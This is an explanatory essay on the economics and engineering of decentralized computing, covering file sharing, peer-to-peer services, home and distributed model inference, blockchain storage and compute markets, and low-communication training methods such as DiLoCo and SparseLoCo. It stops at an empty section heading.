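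One remedy is to reward people who seed one file with faster downloads of another. In the simulations, this achieved 99 percent availability but slowed downloads by 22 percent for over half of the users. It is also hard to enforce between strangers. Because 91.5 percent of pairs who meet while sharing one file never meet again, someone has to keep a record of who is owed what. Invitation-only BitTorrent sites kept central records of each member's uploads and expelled those who gave too little. Blockchain storage markets later tried to solve the same problem with token payments.

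BitTorrent's convenience depended on central services too. Users found files through websites such as Suprnova, where 20 volunteer moderators filtered out fakes so effectively that Pouwelse and colleagues failed to get their own fake files listed. On Christmas Day 2003, one large tracker went offline, and the number of films available through Suprnova fell from 1,675 to 1,017.

### Paid streaming was easier

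BitTorrent accounted for about 35 percent of all internet traffic around 2004, according to research cited in TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Still Dominates Internet's Upstream Traffic*. Later measurements by Sandvine, a network equipment maker, show that its share fell.

| Year | Region | BitTorrent's share of all peak-hour traffic | BitTorrent's share of uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | North America | 17.3% | – |
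| 2012 | North America | 10.3% | 36.8% |
| 2014 | North America | 5% | 25.5% |
| 2015 | North America | 4.4% | 29% |
| 2018 | World | – | 22% |
| 2024 | World, fixed lines | – | 4% |

The 2010 and 2012 figures come from TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Traffic Increases 40% in Half a Year*, and the 2014 upload figure comes from The Next Web's *Netflix now accounts for 35 percent of overall US internet traffic* (2014). The last two come from Fortune (2018) and Slashdot's *BitTorrent Is No Longer the 'King' of Upstream Internet Traffic* (2024). Netflix accounted for 28.8 percent of North American peak traffic in 2012 and 34.9 percent of US peak-hour downloads by 2014.

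BitTorrent traffic grew in 2012, but its share fell because streaming grew faster. The smaller share therefore does not mean that people stopped sharing files. When The Christian Science Monitor's *How streaming video has outpaced file-sharing across the globe* reported the decline, the company behind BitTorrent responded that usage had not dropped. Some file sharers also hide their activity from traffic measurements. The table shows that streaming accounted for most of the growth in online video, but not how many file sharers switched to it.

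Streaming was much more convenient than file sharing. When the last *Lord of the Rings* film appeared on BitTorrent in December 2003, nobody finished downloading it for five days. A film on Netflix starts within seconds, and viewers don't have to worry that the file is fake. Lawsuits also gave people a reason to pay, and traffic figures can't separate their effect from that of convenience.

File sharing's comeback in 2018 is some evidence that convenience matters. TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Traffic is Not Dead, It's Making a Comeback* reports Sandvine's suggestion that the cause was a fragmented legal market, in which viewers needed several subscriptions to see everything they wanted. The comeback did not last. By 2022 BitTorrent's share of uploads was 6 percent in the Americas and nearly 12 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to TorrentFreak. Cohen had suspected early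 on that ease of use might matter more to BitTorrent's success than its technical merits.

### Why Spotify and Skype moved to their own servers

Spotify at first used peer-to-peer delivery, but its listeners never had to think about it. The desktop program fetched the first seconds of a song from Spotify's servers, then took the rest from other listeners where it could. If the other listeners were too slow, it went back to the servers. Gunnar Kreitz and Fredrik Niemelä, who worked on the system, reported in 2010 that 55.4 percent of music data came from the listener's own disk, 35.8 percent from other listeners and only 8.8 percent from Spotify. Half of all songs started within about a quarter of a second.

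Other listeners were therefore supplying four-fifths of the data sent over the network, at almost no cost to Spotify. The company still began phasing out this system in 2014, saying it now had enough servers of its own. Listening was also moving to phones, which had never taken part because uploading drains their batteries and data allowances. Peer-to-peer delivery had saved Spotify money when it was young, but it became less useful as bandwidth got cheaper and the company could afford more servers.

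Skype, launched in 2003, turned its users' well-connected home computers into "supernodes" that kept track of who was online. In December 2010 a bug crashed many copies of the Windows program and disabled a quarter or more of the supernodes. The extra load then overwhelmed many of the others, and Skype was largely unavailable for about a day. In 2012 Microsoft, which had bought the company, replaced the supernodes with about 10,000 servers of its own.

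Phones were a problem for Skype too. A sleeping phone can't relay other people's calls, and a message sent directly between two devices arrives only when both are on. A server can hold the message until the recipient's phone wakes up. Skype moved to servers, though Microsoft still closed it in May 2025. As the sole owner, Microsoft could redesign the network without asking the people whose computers had been running it.

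### Marlinspike's argument about servers

Moxie Marlinspike, a founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, turned such experiences into a general argument against decentralized services, which he first made under his screen name in *Reflections* (moxie0, 2016). He points out that WhatsApp encrypted the messages of over a billion people with a single software update, while email is still mostly unencrypted after decades. A company can change all its software at once, but in a federation a new feature is of little use until most others adopt it, and one person's outdated program limits everyone who writes to that person.

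Marlinspike (2022), in *My first impressions of web3*, adds that people do not want to run their own servers and never will. Companies offer to do it for them, and users gather at the biggest ones. He tested this on blockchain applications by building two. A phone or browser can't hold a whole blockchain, so nearly all such applications got their data from one of two companies, Infura and Alchemy, and did not verify it. When the marketplace OpenSea removed a digital collectible he had made, it also vanished from his phone's wallet app, because the app displayed whatever OpenSea's service returned. The blockchain still recorded the collectible as his.

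In *Some people want to run their own servers*, Staltz objects that a network doesn't need everyone to host. Staltz estimates that 0.2 percent of Mastodon's users run the instances the rest depend on. In the October 2026 count, there was one instance for every 77 monthly users, or 1.3 percent, still a small minority. Staltz agrees that protocols change slowly but sees this as a benefit, because people can build on something stable. Signal itself relies on telephone numbers and on internet protocols that have barely changed in decades.

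Matthew Hodgson, who leads the federated messaging network Matrix, concedes in *On privacy versus freedom* (2020) that matching the features of his team's earlier centralized messaging system took about six times as long as building the original. About 35 percent of Matrix's active users were on a single server. Hodgson still thinks the freedom to choose a server, or the country it is in, is worth the extra work. According to *Signal's Moxie Marlinspike blasts Web3* (Barrett, 2022), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, called Marlinspike's criticism correct for the present but blamed a shortage of money and technical resources that he expected to be temporary.

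These replies show that "never" is too strong and that a willing minority can keep a network going, as a small share of users did on Gnutella. The replies don't show that volunteers can match the speed of a paid team.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Web3*, people will gladly run servers but don't want to administer them. A Mastodon administrator has to keep the machine online, deal with abuse and install urgent repairs, because other people depend on it. Someone running a model on a laptop has none of these duties and can upgrade without coordinating with anyone, just by downloading a new file. Marlinspike's objections therefore hardly apply to a model run at home. They apply fully to a network where strangers run models for one another, because its hosts have to be reliable and may have to switch to a new model together.

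### Why a hosted answer costs less

Home users face an inefficiency that better software can't remove. To produce each token (a word fragment, unrelated to blockchain tokens), a computer has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with about 7.5 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 15 gigabytes. A graphics card that reads 1.5 terabytes a second can read those weights 100 times a second, so one user gets at most 100 tokens a second. The card's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

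A server with 50 users can read the model's weights once and use them to compute the next token for all 50, which is called batching. The extra arithmetic hardly slows the server down, so its total output is nearly 50 times as high as with one user.

The card's arithmetic speed and the data the model stores about each conversation limit the gain. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 15 billion in all, so a card that performs 150 trillion operations a second can produce at most 10,000 tokens a second, however many users it serves. The card must also read the stored data separately for each user. In a model of this size, that data might take up 20 megabytes for a short exchange and 500 megabytes after a few thousand words. The table shows the total output in tokens per second under these assumptions.

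| Users served at once | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97 |
| 10 | 987 | 750 |
| 50 | 4,688 | 1,875 |
| 100 | 8,824 | 2,308 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 2,609 |

When 50 users share a graphics card, each gets 94 tokens a second if their conversations are short, almost as many as someone using the card alone. That falls to about 38 each when the conversations are long. Fifty long conversations also need 40 gigabytes of memory, more than a home graphics card usually has.

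Batching helps only when a host has many requests at once. If 5,000 people each send a question to a different home computer, each computer reads its weights for a single user and the gain is lost. This conflicts with the purpose of a decentralized network, which is to spread work over many small machines. The network could send requests to a few busy hosts instead, but it would then look much more like a cloud company.

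For a single person, the difference in running costs can be too small to notice. If the card draws 300 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens cost about 12 cents at home. On the busy server, with the same power draw, they cost about a quarter of a cent. The card itself is the bigger expense. Someone who generates 50,000 tokens a day uses it for about eight minutes and leaves it idle the rest of the day.

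### When a model at home still makes sense

People who already own a graphics card for games or video editing pay only for electricity. They can also batch their own work if they have many separate jobs, such as summarizing several hundred documents overnight. A model on a laptop keeps working on a plane or during an internet outage, and its owner can keep using the same version for years.

Privacy is probably the strongest reason to run a model at home, but hosted services have begun to compete on it. In 2022, Marlinspike advised accepting that companies will run the servers and using cryptography so that users don't have to trust them. In January 2026 he applied this to AI with Confer, a chat service designed to keep its own operator from reading conversations (Gülen, 2026, *Signal co-founder launches privacy-focused AI service Confer*).

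Confer relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from looking inside. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) explains how a chat with such a system can work. The user's device and the sealed environment first agree on a temporary secret key. The environment then proves that it is running on a genuine chip in its protected mode. After that, the device encrypts each message, and only the sealed environment can decrypt it. The server can still use powerful chips, so the user isn't limited to a small model.

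Sealed servers can have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's similar system for WhatsApp. Before launch, the auditors found several vulnerabilities that broke its promise of privacy, and Meta fixed them. Users of such a service have to trust the chip's maker and hope that auditors have found the serious mistakes. Someone running a model at home has to trust only their own computer, though that may be insecure too. Sealed servers may be private enough for most people, which would leave fewer with a strong reason to run models themselves.

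### Splitting a model among strangers

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. EXO Labs, which makes software for linking home devices, says it ran the model around the end of 2024 on eight Mac Mini computers connected over one local network. It reported a speed of about five tokens a second, roughly as fast as people read.

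Petals, which Alexander Borzunov and colleagues released in 2022, splits a model across volunteers' machines over the internet. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers. The user's computer turns the text into numbers, sends them through each group of layers in order, and picks a token from the final result. This repeats for every token.

Delay is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, because only a few dozen kilobytes travel between machines for each token. If the data passes through six machines and each transfer takes 40 milliseconds, a token takes at least 240 milliseconds, which limits output to about four tokens a second however fast the processors are. Petals generated about one token a second with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and up to six with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. That was up to ten times faster than running such a model on one computer that keeps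 reloading weights into its graphics card, but much slower than a hosted chatbot.

Petals also had Gnutella's weakness, because people could use it without hosting anything. Its developers proposed points that hosts could earn and later spend on faster service. They could not simply copy BitTorrent's rule, which works because two people downloading the same file each have pieces the other wants and can check each piece against its fingerprint. Someone who asks a model a question usually has no computation to offer that the host needs at that moment, and can't easily tell whether the host ran the right model. Users also lose privacy, since the volunteers who host the first layers can reconstruct the text they receive.

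Phone-based networks such as Acurast pay people for the use of their spare smartphones for computing. Memory speed roughly limits how fast a phone can run a language model. A good phone reads about 70 gigabytes a second, so a model with 8 billion weights compressed to 4 gigabytes can produce at most 17 tokens a second, and fewer once the phone gets hot. A 70-billion-weight model in the same format needs nine such phones. The phones run one after another, so reading the weights takes half a second per token. If each transfer between phones takes 40 milliseconds, the group produces little more than one token a second.

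Phones are better suited to each running a small model, but people who want a small model can run it on their own phone. The remaining customers for a phone network are those who have many small jobs and don't mind waiting, and servers that batch those jobs can do them with far fewer machines.

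## Blockchain markets for storage and computing

Unlike file-sharing networks, blockchain markets pay their suppliers, and they can do so from the first day because they create the tokens they pay with. These payments can attract plenty of suppliers, but they don't attract customers to rent the machines.

### Paying suppliers before there are customers

Customers won't come to a market with nothing to rent, and owners won't connect machines that nobody hires. Emissions get the owners to move first. Suppose a network creates *E* tokens a year that sell for *P* dollars each, customers spend *R* dollars a year, and one unit of capacity costs a supplier *c* dollars a year. If all the money goes to suppliers, they keep joining until it only just covers their costs, at a capacity of

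*K* = (*E* × *P* + *R*) / *c*

With 20 million tokens at $2 each and a cost of $20 per unit, suppliers offer 2 million units even if *R* is zero. If the token falls to $1, half of that capacity no longer covers its cost. The people who buy the suppliers' tokens are paying for the hardware. Crypto Breaking's *io.net’s New Tokenomics Links Burns to GPU Demand* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which supply can rise under a fixed emission schedule while usage lags, which can lower the token's price and drive operators away.

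Filecoin, the storage market, pays its suppliers through block rewards, which are new tokens given to whoever adds the next block to the blockchain. Suppliers with more storage have a better chance of winning them. Chan (2026), in *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update*, describes a first phase of building capacity from 2020 to 2022 and a push for paying customers that began only in 2025. Capacity peaked in 2022 at roughly 17 exbibytes (about 20 million terabytes), when customers' data filled only a few percent of it.

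Filecoin's designers had tried to prevent this. *Motivation for FIL+ premium* explains that data a reviewer had verified as useful counted ten times as much as other storage, and so earned ten times the reward. That gave suppliers a strong reason to pass off worthless files as a customer's. Filecoin's *Solstice* (2026) concedes that the system created opportunities for gaming and that verification has become a weak sign of useful data. In the third quarter of 2025, after the network tightened its standards, capacity fell by 10 percent but stored data fell by only 1 percent, according to MEXC, so most of the capacity that left had evidently been empty.

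Under the Solstice plan, 5 percent of each block reward would go to services that bring in paying customers. That share could rise in steps towards 50 percent, but each step requires customer payments to reach a target. If they fall short, the network destroys the tokens it would have paid out. Chan reports that the plan was accepted in September 2026 and awaits a network upgrade.

Rohlfs's idea of subsidizing the first telephone subscribers made sense because each subscriber made the service more useful to the next. Filecoin instead subsidized storage suppliers, and a customer who needs one disk doesn't benefit when the network adds a thousandth empty one.

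### How a rental works

On Akash, a market for renting processors, a customer lists the software to run, the memory and type of graphics card (GPU) it needs, and a maximum price. Providers, from data centers to individual GPU owners, bid for the job (Daodu, 2026, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*). The customer accepts a bid, and the winning provider runs the software until the lease ends.

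Prices are in dollars, but since March 2026 payments have gone through Akash's token, AKT. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* explains the steps. If a customer pays $100 when AKT costs 50 cents, the system buys 200 AKT on the open market, destroys ("burns") them and issues credits worth $100. The provider later exchanges the credits for newly created AKT at the current price. If AKT has risen to 62.5 cents, the provider gets 160 tokens and the total supply shrinks by 40. If it has fallen to 40 cents, the provider gets 250 and the supply grows by 50.

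In Akash's own quarterly report, *Akash Network*, Javed (2026) presents this as a way for every rental to create demand for AKT. But a provider with an electricity bill to pay will sell the new tokens, which cancels most of that demand.

Nothing in this sequence proves that the provider did the work. Someone renting a web server will notice if it stops, but someone who orders a long calculation may not be able to tell whether the answer is right.

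### Checking a file is easier than checking a computation

A stored file doesn't change, so its owner can prepare a test in advance. The owner divides a one-gigabyte file into a million pieces and computes a short digital fingerprint of each, then repeatedly combines pairs of fingerprints into new ones until only one is left. The owner keeps only that last fingerprint. To test the provider, the owner asks for a random piece and the 20 fingerprints that link it to the saved one, a request the provider can meet only if it has the piece.

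If a provider has thrown away 1 percent of the file, one test has a 1 percent chance of catching it, and *k* tests have a chance of 1 − 0.99^*k*. With 460 tests the chance is 99 percent, and the answers total less than a megabyte. Filecoin introduced a check of this general kind, Proof of Data Possession, in 2025. It proves that the provider has the data, but not that the provider will hand it over when asked.

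A computation has no such fingerprint, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. A host paid to run a model with 70 billion weights could run one with 8 billion, save most of the cost and still return fluent text. Honest hosts' results also differ slightly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. A tiny difference can change one word of a model's answer and then everything after it. Any check therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest host can go undetected if its results stay within that tolerance.

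There are four main remedies. The costs below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Remedy | Added cost | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two other hosts repeat every job | 200% | The hosts are not working together |
| A checker repeats 2% of jobs | About 2%, plus deposits | The checker is honest and the deposits are large enough |
| A sealed part of the chip runs the job | Often a few percent | The chip's maker |
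| The host supplies a cryptographic proof | Often a thousandfold or more | The mathematics and the software |

Spot checks deter cheating only if hosts who are caught pay a penalty. A host who skips a $1 job saves $1, and a checker who repeats 2 percent of jobs will catch the cheating only once in 50 times. Cheating therefore remains profitable unless the host stands to lose a deposit of more than $50. Requiring such deposits favors established providers over a student with one graphics card.

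Checking a language model's answer takes less work than generating it. The host has to read the model's weights again for every token it generates, but a checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens while reading the weights once. The checker still needs a machine that can hold the model.

Unlike repetition and spot checks, sealed hardware also hides the customer's data from the host, but most ordinary home graphics cards lack it. Akash added it for some providers in July 2026, but Simplify's *Akash Network* lists missing tools for attestation, the step in which the chip proves it is genuine, and early requests that drew no bids. Cryptographic proofs require the least trust, but they currently take so much computation that they suit small calculations much better than large models.

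### What customers pay

Suppliers earn both customer payments and newly issued tokens, but only the customer payments are a sign of demand. The table gives recent figures for four markets.

| Network | Capacity | In use | Customer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filecoin | 3.0 exbibytes (late 2025) | 36% | $59,327 a year through Filecoin Pay (August 2026) |
| Akash | 334 GPUs (early 2026) | 84 GPUs, or 25% | $314,304 in 30 days (to early December 2026) |
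| Render | 5,600 machines since launch | – | $2.65 million in a year (to early December 2026) |
| io.net | – | – | Over $20 million a year (2026, weak source) |

Filecoin's capacity figures come from ChainCatcher's *Messari releases Filecoin Q3 report* (2025), and its payment figures come from Chan, who writes for a site that promotes Filecoin. Spending figures for Akash and Render come from DefiLlama, which reads payments from blockchains. Render's machine count comes from Render Network Foundation's *Render Network stats* and includes machines that have since left the network.

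Filecoin publishes enough to compare the two kinds of income. Its suppliers receive about 22 million new tokens a year. At a price of *P* dollars per token, the ratio of emissions to customer payments is

22,000,000 × *P* / 59,327 ≈ 371 × *P*

If a token is worth $1, suppliers get $371 in new tokens for every dollar that customers pay through Filecoin Pay. At 50 cents a token, the figure is $185. These figures overstate the imbalance because some customers pay resellers or storage companies directly, outside Filecoin Pay. Filecoin Pay is also new, and payments through it are growing fast, from an annual rate of $663 in January 2026. But even if those payments grew a hundredfold, the new tokens would still be worth more than three times as much at $1 each.

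Filecoin's newest service, Fil One, charges $4.99 per terabyte per month and nothing for downloads. Amazon has long listed its standard storage at about $23, plus roughly $90 for each terabyte downloaded. Discount storage companies have charged around $6 to $8, so Fil One saves customers little compared with them. At Fil One's price, $59,327 would pay for about 990 terabytes for a year. The network held about 1.25 million terabytes of data in late 2025, so either most of it is paid for elsewhere or suppliers are storing it for the block rewards.

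Akash's results are mixed. Its lease revenue fell 45 percent from the previous quarter to $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of new leases rose 27 percent. TokenPost, citing the research firm Messari for these numbers, reports GPU utilization of 33.7 percent, although 84 of 334 GPUs is 25 percent. Akash Network claimed a consistent 60 percent for 2025. The $5 million in spending that Javed celebrates is the total since Akash began, though others have repeated it as the figure for one quarter. Business has since picked up, and Akash took in more in the 30 days to early December than in the whole first quarter of 2026.

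Render began as a market for drawing the frames of animated films and has expanded into AI. Its customers spent $834,203 in October 2026, a third of the year's total, and less than $235,000 in most other months. Render Network Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that operators receive new tokens on a fixed schedule, both for finished jobs and for keeping machines available. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), the network could issue up to 9.1 million tokens in the first year of this system, and it burned just over 1 million in 2025 as customers paid for jobs. These figures cover different years, so they can't be compared exactly. BlockEden.xyz also reports that Salad, which rents out gamers' graphics cards, expected $4.3 million in first-year revenue from joining Render, more than all of Render's customers spent in the past year.

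The io.net revenue figure, the largest number in the table, is poorly sourced because it comes from Own Your Mind, an unsigned review site. *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens*, a sponsored release in The Defiant, reports an $8 million contract and more than 4 billion AI tokens (word fragments) a day. Akash claims 1.7 billion a day on one marketplace. Small models can produce these volumes on little hardware. One graphics card serving 50 people at once can produce about 400 million tokens a day, so about ten could produce io.net's total. Larger models need many more cards.

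In June 2026 io.net gave up its fixed schedule for issuing tokens. DEXTools' *io.net Overhauls Tokenomics With Demand-Linked Incentive Dynamic Engine* (2026) describes a new system that sets a dollar target for suppliers' pay and issues new tokens only as needed to reach it. This avoids paying for capacity beyond the target, but when the token's price falls, io.net must issue more tokens to cover the same shortfall. At 11.4 cents per token, covering a $1 million shortfall takes about 8.8 million new tokens, and at half that price it takes twice as many.

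Golem has no emissions because it created all of its one billion tokens for its 2016 sale. *E* in the formula is therefore zero, and providers depend on customers for income, apart from occasional promotions. Golem has stayed small too, which suggests that ending the subsidy removes idle machines but doesn't bring in customers.

### Bittensor pays for scores

Bittensor uses newly issued tokens to pay for AI work instead of storage or machines. It has 128 divisions called subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text, making images or predicting how proteins fold. Whoever creates a subnet writes its rules. Up to 256 participants work in each subnet, either as miners, who perform the task, or as validators, who test and score the miners.

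*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains how validators' scores determine what miners are paid. About every 72 minutes, the blockchain collects the scores, finds the median weighted by each validator's stake, and lowers any higher score to that median. Suppose three validators with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake give a miner scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.50. The weighted median is 0.12, so the 0.50 counts as 0.12 and the miner's combined score is 0.112 instead of 0.207. Validators whose scores differ from the consensus also earn less, which discourages them from favoring friends but also from being the first to recognize unusual work.

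The network has created half a token every 12 seconds since December 2025, or 3,600 a day. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, put the token's price at about $345 in March 2026, which makes a day's tokens worth $1.24 million. Miners get 41 percent of a subnet's emissions, validators 41 percent and the subnet's owner 18 percent. Across all subnets, miners would therefore get about $509,000 a day, validators the same amount and owners about $224,000.

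In practice, across the Bittensor subnets Lui and Sun studied, miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with the trust scores that measured their performance (0.10 to 0.30). The study's data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it divides emissions. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company.

Since that change, investors have largely decided which subnets get paid. Each subnet has its own token, which people buy by depositing Bittensor's main token, TAO, in a pool. Subnets that attract more TAO receive more emissions. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, shows how this system can raise a token's price even when the subnet has no customers. The price in a pool is the amount of TAO divided by the amount of the subnet's token, and the product of the two amounts stays fixed when someone buys. Spending 10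 TAO in a pool that holds 1,000 TAO therefore raises the price by about 2 percent, compared with only 0.2 percent in a pool that holds 10,000.

If people spend their Bittensor emissions on subnet tokens, the tokens of small subnets should gain most, and halving emissions should halve their advantage. Before Bittensor halved emissions on 14 December 2025, the smallest third of subnet tokens outperformed the largest third by 1.17 percent a day. Afterwards, the gap was 0.51 percent a day. Some of the drop may have other causes, but it is close to what was predicted, so a rising subnet token is poor evidence that anyone wants the subnet's product.

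Outside revenue is harder to establish. The blockchain records every emission, but not any sales a subnet makes for dollars through an ordinary website. Some subnets publish figures, but there is no reliable total for the network. At March's price, the subnets would together need about $450 million a year from customers to match what Bittensor pays out, which is about 170 times what Render's customers spend.

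### Why miners turned to renting out machines and buildings

CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies that rent out GPUs, started in 2017 by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. When Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, miners around the world lost the main source of income from their graphics cards. Blockchain compute markets were already recruiting owners of such cards, and many miners tried these markets, but the large revenues went to centralized companies. Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's revenue rose from $15.8 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024.

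Training large models requires very fast connections between chips, while mining requires almost none. Most mining cards were also consumer models with little memory, so CoreWeave grew by buying data-center chips. Nvidia helped the company by reserving some of its scarce supply for new cloud companies.

Large jobs also need every machine to keep working. If each machine is available 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a group of eight is fully available 92 percent of the time. For 100 machines that falls to 37 percent, and for 1,000 it is practically zero. When a machine fails, a data center has spares and technicians on site, while a decentralized market has to find a replacement and copy the work to it across the internet.

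Buyers also want contracts. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* describes a five-year agreement to supply Cohere, an AI company, with dedicated GPUs. That is about $105 million a year from one customer, 40 times Render's annual total. Akash's 334 GPUs would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announces contracts for future GPU capacity. These could help small buyers plan, but someone still has to own enough chips to fulfill them.

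Bitcoin miners' specialized chips can't run AI, so the miners turned to leasing out their sites, which had large electricity connections and buildings to put chips in. Ionic, one such miner, expects leasing to provide 90 to 92 percent of its 2026 revenue of $190 million to $195 million, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Revenue Rises 31% as AI Leasing Replaces Bitcoin Mining*. The cloud company Nscale has leased one of Ionic's sites for ten and a half years. *Riot Platforms reports 2Q26 results* (Shih, 2026) describes a similar change at Riot, another miner. A bank will lend much more readily against a ten-year lease than against income in a volatile token.

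### Where compute markets have an advantage

The best argument for these markets is that the hardware already exists. The opinion piece *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) puts the idle share at 95%. Even if the true share is much lower, an idle card is cheap to use. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a card that draws 300 watts costs its owner about 4.5 cents an hour in electricity. A company that buys a $2,000 card to rent out has to recover another 7.6 cents an hour over three years, even if the card is rented the whole time. Using idle cards avoids that expense, but the saving also has to cover verification and failed jobs. Akash began testing a service for home GPU owners in February 2026.

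Rendering film frames is close to ideal work for such machines. Each frame is a separate job, so the computers don't need fast links to each other. If one drops out, another can redo its frame, and an artist can often see whether the result is wrong. Render's users have produced more than 82 million frames this way. Similar AI jobs, such as labeling a million photographs or testing many small models, could also run this way, provided the data isn't confidential.

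Javed also argues that decentralized networks are more resilient, since machines in homes in Seoul and Frankfurt would have kept running after attacks on data centers in the Gulf. Large clouds also have data centers on several continents, but a customer of one company still depends on that company's decisions. Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, estimates in Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri* that half of what people pay for online subscriptions ends up with cloud providers. That estimate comes from someone selling an alternative, but big clouds do ration scarce chips, favor buyers who commit for years and leave some countries unserved. A permissionless market will rent one GPU for an afternoon to a student without a credit history, and Amazon's greater reliability matters little to a student whom no cloud will serve.

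## How a model is trained over the internet

Computers can render film frames without contacting one another, but in ordinary training they exchange gradients as large as the model after every step. Covenant-72B, a model that strangers trained together over the internet, has about 72 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, over a connection that uploads 110 megabits a second, a single exchange takes

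72,000,000,000 × 32 / 110,000,000 ≈ 20,900 seconds, or about 5.8 hours

A training run needs tens of thousands of steps or more. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million weights.

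*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) disputed the consensus that slow connections made training over the internet infeasible. Long, founder of the start-up Pluralis Research, cited a model with 1.3 billion weights that was trained over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed. Volunteers had also used consumer hardware to finish in 22 days a training run that would have taken a server with eight data-center GPUs more than three months (*Unextractable Protocol Models*, 2026). But only approved volunteers could take part, and the organizers assumed that everyone's calculations were correct.

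### Exchanging less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method based on pseudo-gradients. If the shared weights are *w* and participant *i* ends up with *w*ᵢ after training separately, its pseudo-gradient is Δᵢ = *w* − *w*ᵢ. The participants average their pseudo-gradients into *A* and update the shared weights:

*m*(new) = *β* × *m*(old) + *A*

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *α* × (*A* + *β* × *m*(new))

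With *β* = 0 and *α* = 1, the new weights would be the average of everyone's copies. The term *m*, called momentum, is a running total of earlier changes in which older changes count for less. It makes the weights move faster in directions that recur from round to round.

DiLoCo works clearly better with momentum. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 512 million weights, trained on eight simulated participants, reached a loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. Loss is lower when a model gives higher probability to the word fragments that actually come next. This gap means that the model trained without momentum typically gives the right fragment about 10 percent less probability.

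Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo can run for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500. Another start-up, Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The servers exchanged pseudo-gradients every 100 steps, at 8 bits per weight instead of 32. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round of INTELLECT-1's training had about 38 minutes of computation and 8.3 minutes of communication, so the GPUs were training 82 percent of the time. For a model with 72 billion weights, one upload at 8 bits per weight would still take 87 minutes over a 110-megabit connection.

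### Sending only the largest changes

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues developed. Each participant sends only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient and saves the rest for later:

*u*ᵢ = *β* × *e*ᵢ(old) + Δᵢ

*c*ᵢ = *Q*(Top-*k*(*u*ᵢ))

*e*ᵢ(new) = *u*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *α* × (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) / *N*

The first line adds the latest changes to *e*ᵢ, the remainder that the participant has not yet sent, which shrinks by 5 percent each round (*β* = 0.95). Top-*k* then keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero, and *Q* rounds each remaining entry to one of four values, which takes 2 bits. The third line saves whatever the participant did not send, a technique called error feedback. In the last line, the *N* participants average what they sent and update the shared weights.

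Suppose a weight's change is 0.3 in every round, and a participant sends only entries above 1. The saved amount grows from 0.3 to 0.585, 0.856 and then 1.113, so the participant sends it in the fourth round. Without error feedback, the participant would never send that change.

To train Covenant-72B, participants divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

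Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on their 512-million-weight model. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both took 15 steps between exchanges, and SparseLoCo sent about 3 percent of the entries.

| Method | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total per participant | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

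SparseLoCo sent a thirtieth as much data as DiLoCo and still produced a better model. Sarfi and colleagues think this is because the saved remainder accumulates changes over many rounds, much as momentum does. In one test, they gave each DiLoCo participant its own momentum and kept deleting its largest entries, as error feedback does, and the loss barely changed. SparseLoCo also did worse when participants sent nearly everything, since that left little to accumulate. The choice of entries matters too, since sending the same number at random raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98.

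### Do Covenant's 70 seconds add up?

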